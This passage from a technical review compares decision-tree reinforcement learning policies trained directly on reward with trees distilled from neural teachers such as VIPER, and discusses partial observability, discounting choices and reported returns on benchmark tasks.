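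In the four-cell grid, the agent starts with only the information that x and y lie between 0 and 2. It can test whether x is at most 1. The agent doesn't move during a test, but it receives a small penalty, and the bounds on x tighten to 0 and 1 or to 1 and 2. It can then run another test or move. After a move, the bounds go back to 0 and 2.

The agent must choose its questions and moves using only the bounds. Each set of bounds then corresponds to one node of a tree, where the questions are tests and the moves are leaves, and a short program can write out the tree. A neural network can do the learning because the tree reproduces its behaviour exactly, so the conversion loses no return. A second network, used only in training, takes the full state as input and estimates future reward.

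Topin and colleagues applied this idea to three learning algorithms and compared the results with VIPER's. On the 200-step cart-pole with trees of depth 2, their average returns were 198.7, 199.3 and 200, while VIPER's was 200. In a production task where some items require others, their best version matched VIPER's return with trees of average depth 3.9, compared with about 6 for VIPER.

Another task, PotholeWorld, was designed to expose the weakness of copying. A car drives 50 units along a three-lane road. Lane 1 is safe but gives 10% less reward, and each pothole in the other two lanes subtracts 5 points. An expert switches between lanes 2 and 3 to avoid the potholes and earns close to 50. A shallow tree can't represent all those switches. It should stay in lane 1, for a return of about 45, but the expert never drives there, so copying the expert doesn't teach the tree to do so. If the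 potholes are 1.5 units apart on average, a tree that always chose lane 2 would hit about 17 of them and finish near −33. Under tight depth limits, VIPER's trees did earn much less than trees trained on the reward.

### Why learning the tests is hard

Kohler and colleagues replied in 2026 that this larger task is partially observable, so the agent has to act without seeing the state it is in. Before the first question, all four cells of the grid look the same. The value of asking a question depends on which cells the agent tends to be in, which depends on what it does after every other set of bounds. Changing one decision can therefore change the value of all the others, but ordinary Q-learning relies on being able to improve them separately. Finding the best fixed policy of this kind is NP-hard even when all the probabilities are known.

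To test how much this matters, they ran Q-learning on the grid with many combinations of training settings, for a million steps each time. It found an optimal policy in 50% of runs on the ordinary task, where the agent sees its position, and also in 50% when the agent could ask questions as well as see its position. When the agent saw only the bounds, Q-learning found the optimal one-test tree in 3% of runs. Some settings were poor, since half the runs failed even when the position was visible, but the same settings succeeded far less often once it was hidden. Giving the learner the full state during training, as Topin and colleagues had done, helped only somewhat. Most failed runs ended with a tree that had no tests.

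Another experiment used a classification problem with four points, where the next state is random whatever the agent does. The agent's actions therefore can't affect which underlying states share a set of bounds. The learners consistently found the best tree on this problem.

The grid experiment may have been harder because it discounts questions differently from the 2021 method. Topin and colleagues use a separate discount factor close to 1 for questions, so asking one barely reduces the value of later rewards. Kohler and colleagues discount questions like any other step. By their formulas, with γ = 0.99 and no bonus for questions, the one-test tree is worth 48.8 and the tree that always goes right is worth 49.75, so the learner has no reason to ask anything. They therefore added a bonus for each question. With a bonus of 0.5, the one-test tree is worth 73.9, but asking questions forever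 is worth 50. With no discount on questions, the one-test tree would be worth 99.0 without any bonus, almost twice as much as always going right. That would make the useful tree stand out more, although the agent still wouldn't see its position.

This objection doesn't apply to their cart-pole experiment, which had no discounting. They tried 12 versions of the larger task with a modified PPO and a modified DQN, and trained each combination 20 times. The results below are for the 200-step version with trees of depth 2.

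| Method | Result | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Modified PPO | average of the best combination | 139 |
| Modified PPO | best single tree | about 175 |
| Modified DQN | average of the best combination | 53 |
| Modified DQN | best single tree | about 160 |
| Imitation | typical tree | 185 |
| VIPER with a DQN teacher | best single tree | 200 |

VIPER's best tree of depth 2 has the maximum score, so the representation gap at this size is 0. The best direct method scored 61 points below that maximum on average, and a typical copied tree scored 15 below it. The most common trees from direct training did nothing useful and scored about 10.

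These averages are far below the roughly 199 that Topin and colleagues reported. They didn't explain how they enforced the depth limit on cart-pole, so Kohler and colleagues had to try several ways, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, a method is hard to rely on if it works only with an unstated detail.

### Wrong target or hard search

Critics of copying are right that it optimizes the wrong objective. The four-cell grid and PotholeWorld were built to show this, and Frozen Lake shows it too, although it was not designed for that purpose. But the loss seems to be greatest in very small trees. On the 12-by-12 Frozen Lake, VIPER with eight leaves lost 81% of its teacher's advantage. With 16 leaves, in the 2024 study, it scored 0.62 and its teacher scored 0.64. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different teachers and different measures of return, but it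 agrees with the finding that VIPER and DTPO perform alike at 128 leaves.

Many of DTPO's wins are also weak evidence about imitation itself. On the cart-pole, 3D navigation, tiger and tree-shaped network tasks, VIPER's tree did at least as well as its DQN teacher, but the DQN was poor. PPO learned good policies on all four, so a tree copied from the PPO network might have done much better. Tic-tac-toe is the clearest case in which the teacher was good and training on reward still produced a much better tree than imitation did at the same size.

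The opposing claim, that direct training is too hard to be worthwhile, holds for agents that learn which tests to make, but not for direct training in general. DTPO won on several tasks, and SYMPOL, which trains a hard tree by gradient descent, clearly beat distilled trees of similar size on Pendulum. Kohler and colleagues themselves recommend either imitation or trees with a fixed structure, and they count DTPO and SYMPOL among the latter. With a known model and few enough states, solving for the tree is better than either, because a solver can prove that a tree is optimal.

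The approaches can also be combined. Li and colleagues keep the teacher but choose actions by their advantage, which brings the target closer to return. DtPAYNT reduced a 236-test tree that copied a fixed policy, using the model to decide which parts were worth keeping.

### Where the split is known

Exact figures for both gaps exist only for tiny tasks, such as the four-cell grid and the seven tasks on which OMDT finished. These tasks have at most a few hundred states, and the trees have at most eight leaves.

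If a small tree reaches the maximum score, as on 200-step cart-pole, that shows without a search for the best tree that limiting the policy to a tree of that size loses no return. On Atari Pong, VIPER's 64-leaf tree scored one point below the maximum, so the limit of 64 leaves can account for a loss of at most one point.

For lunar lander, only limits are available. On the continuous version, Ringer and Tokic's pruned trees show that the representation gap with about 32 leaves is at most about 75 points, and it could be much smaller.

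Nobody has computed an optimal tree for the simulated walking and running robots, and existing methods are far from able to. Dividing each of half-cheetah's 17 features into five bands would give about 760 billion states, while OMDT can handle roughly 10,000. Exhaustive search needs a short list of possible actions, and Demirović and colleagues call optimal trees for continuous actions an open challenge. Even if each of the six torques could take only two values, there would be 64 actions, and with five thresholds per feature there would be about 10²⁸ possible trees of depth 3.

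INTERPRETER's reported success on half-cheetah suggests that the tree itself loses almost no return there when its tests can compare two features. Its failure on Hopper and Walker2d could mean that a tree with about 32 leaves is too small to keep these robots upright, or that a tree of that size could do so but the copying didn't find it.
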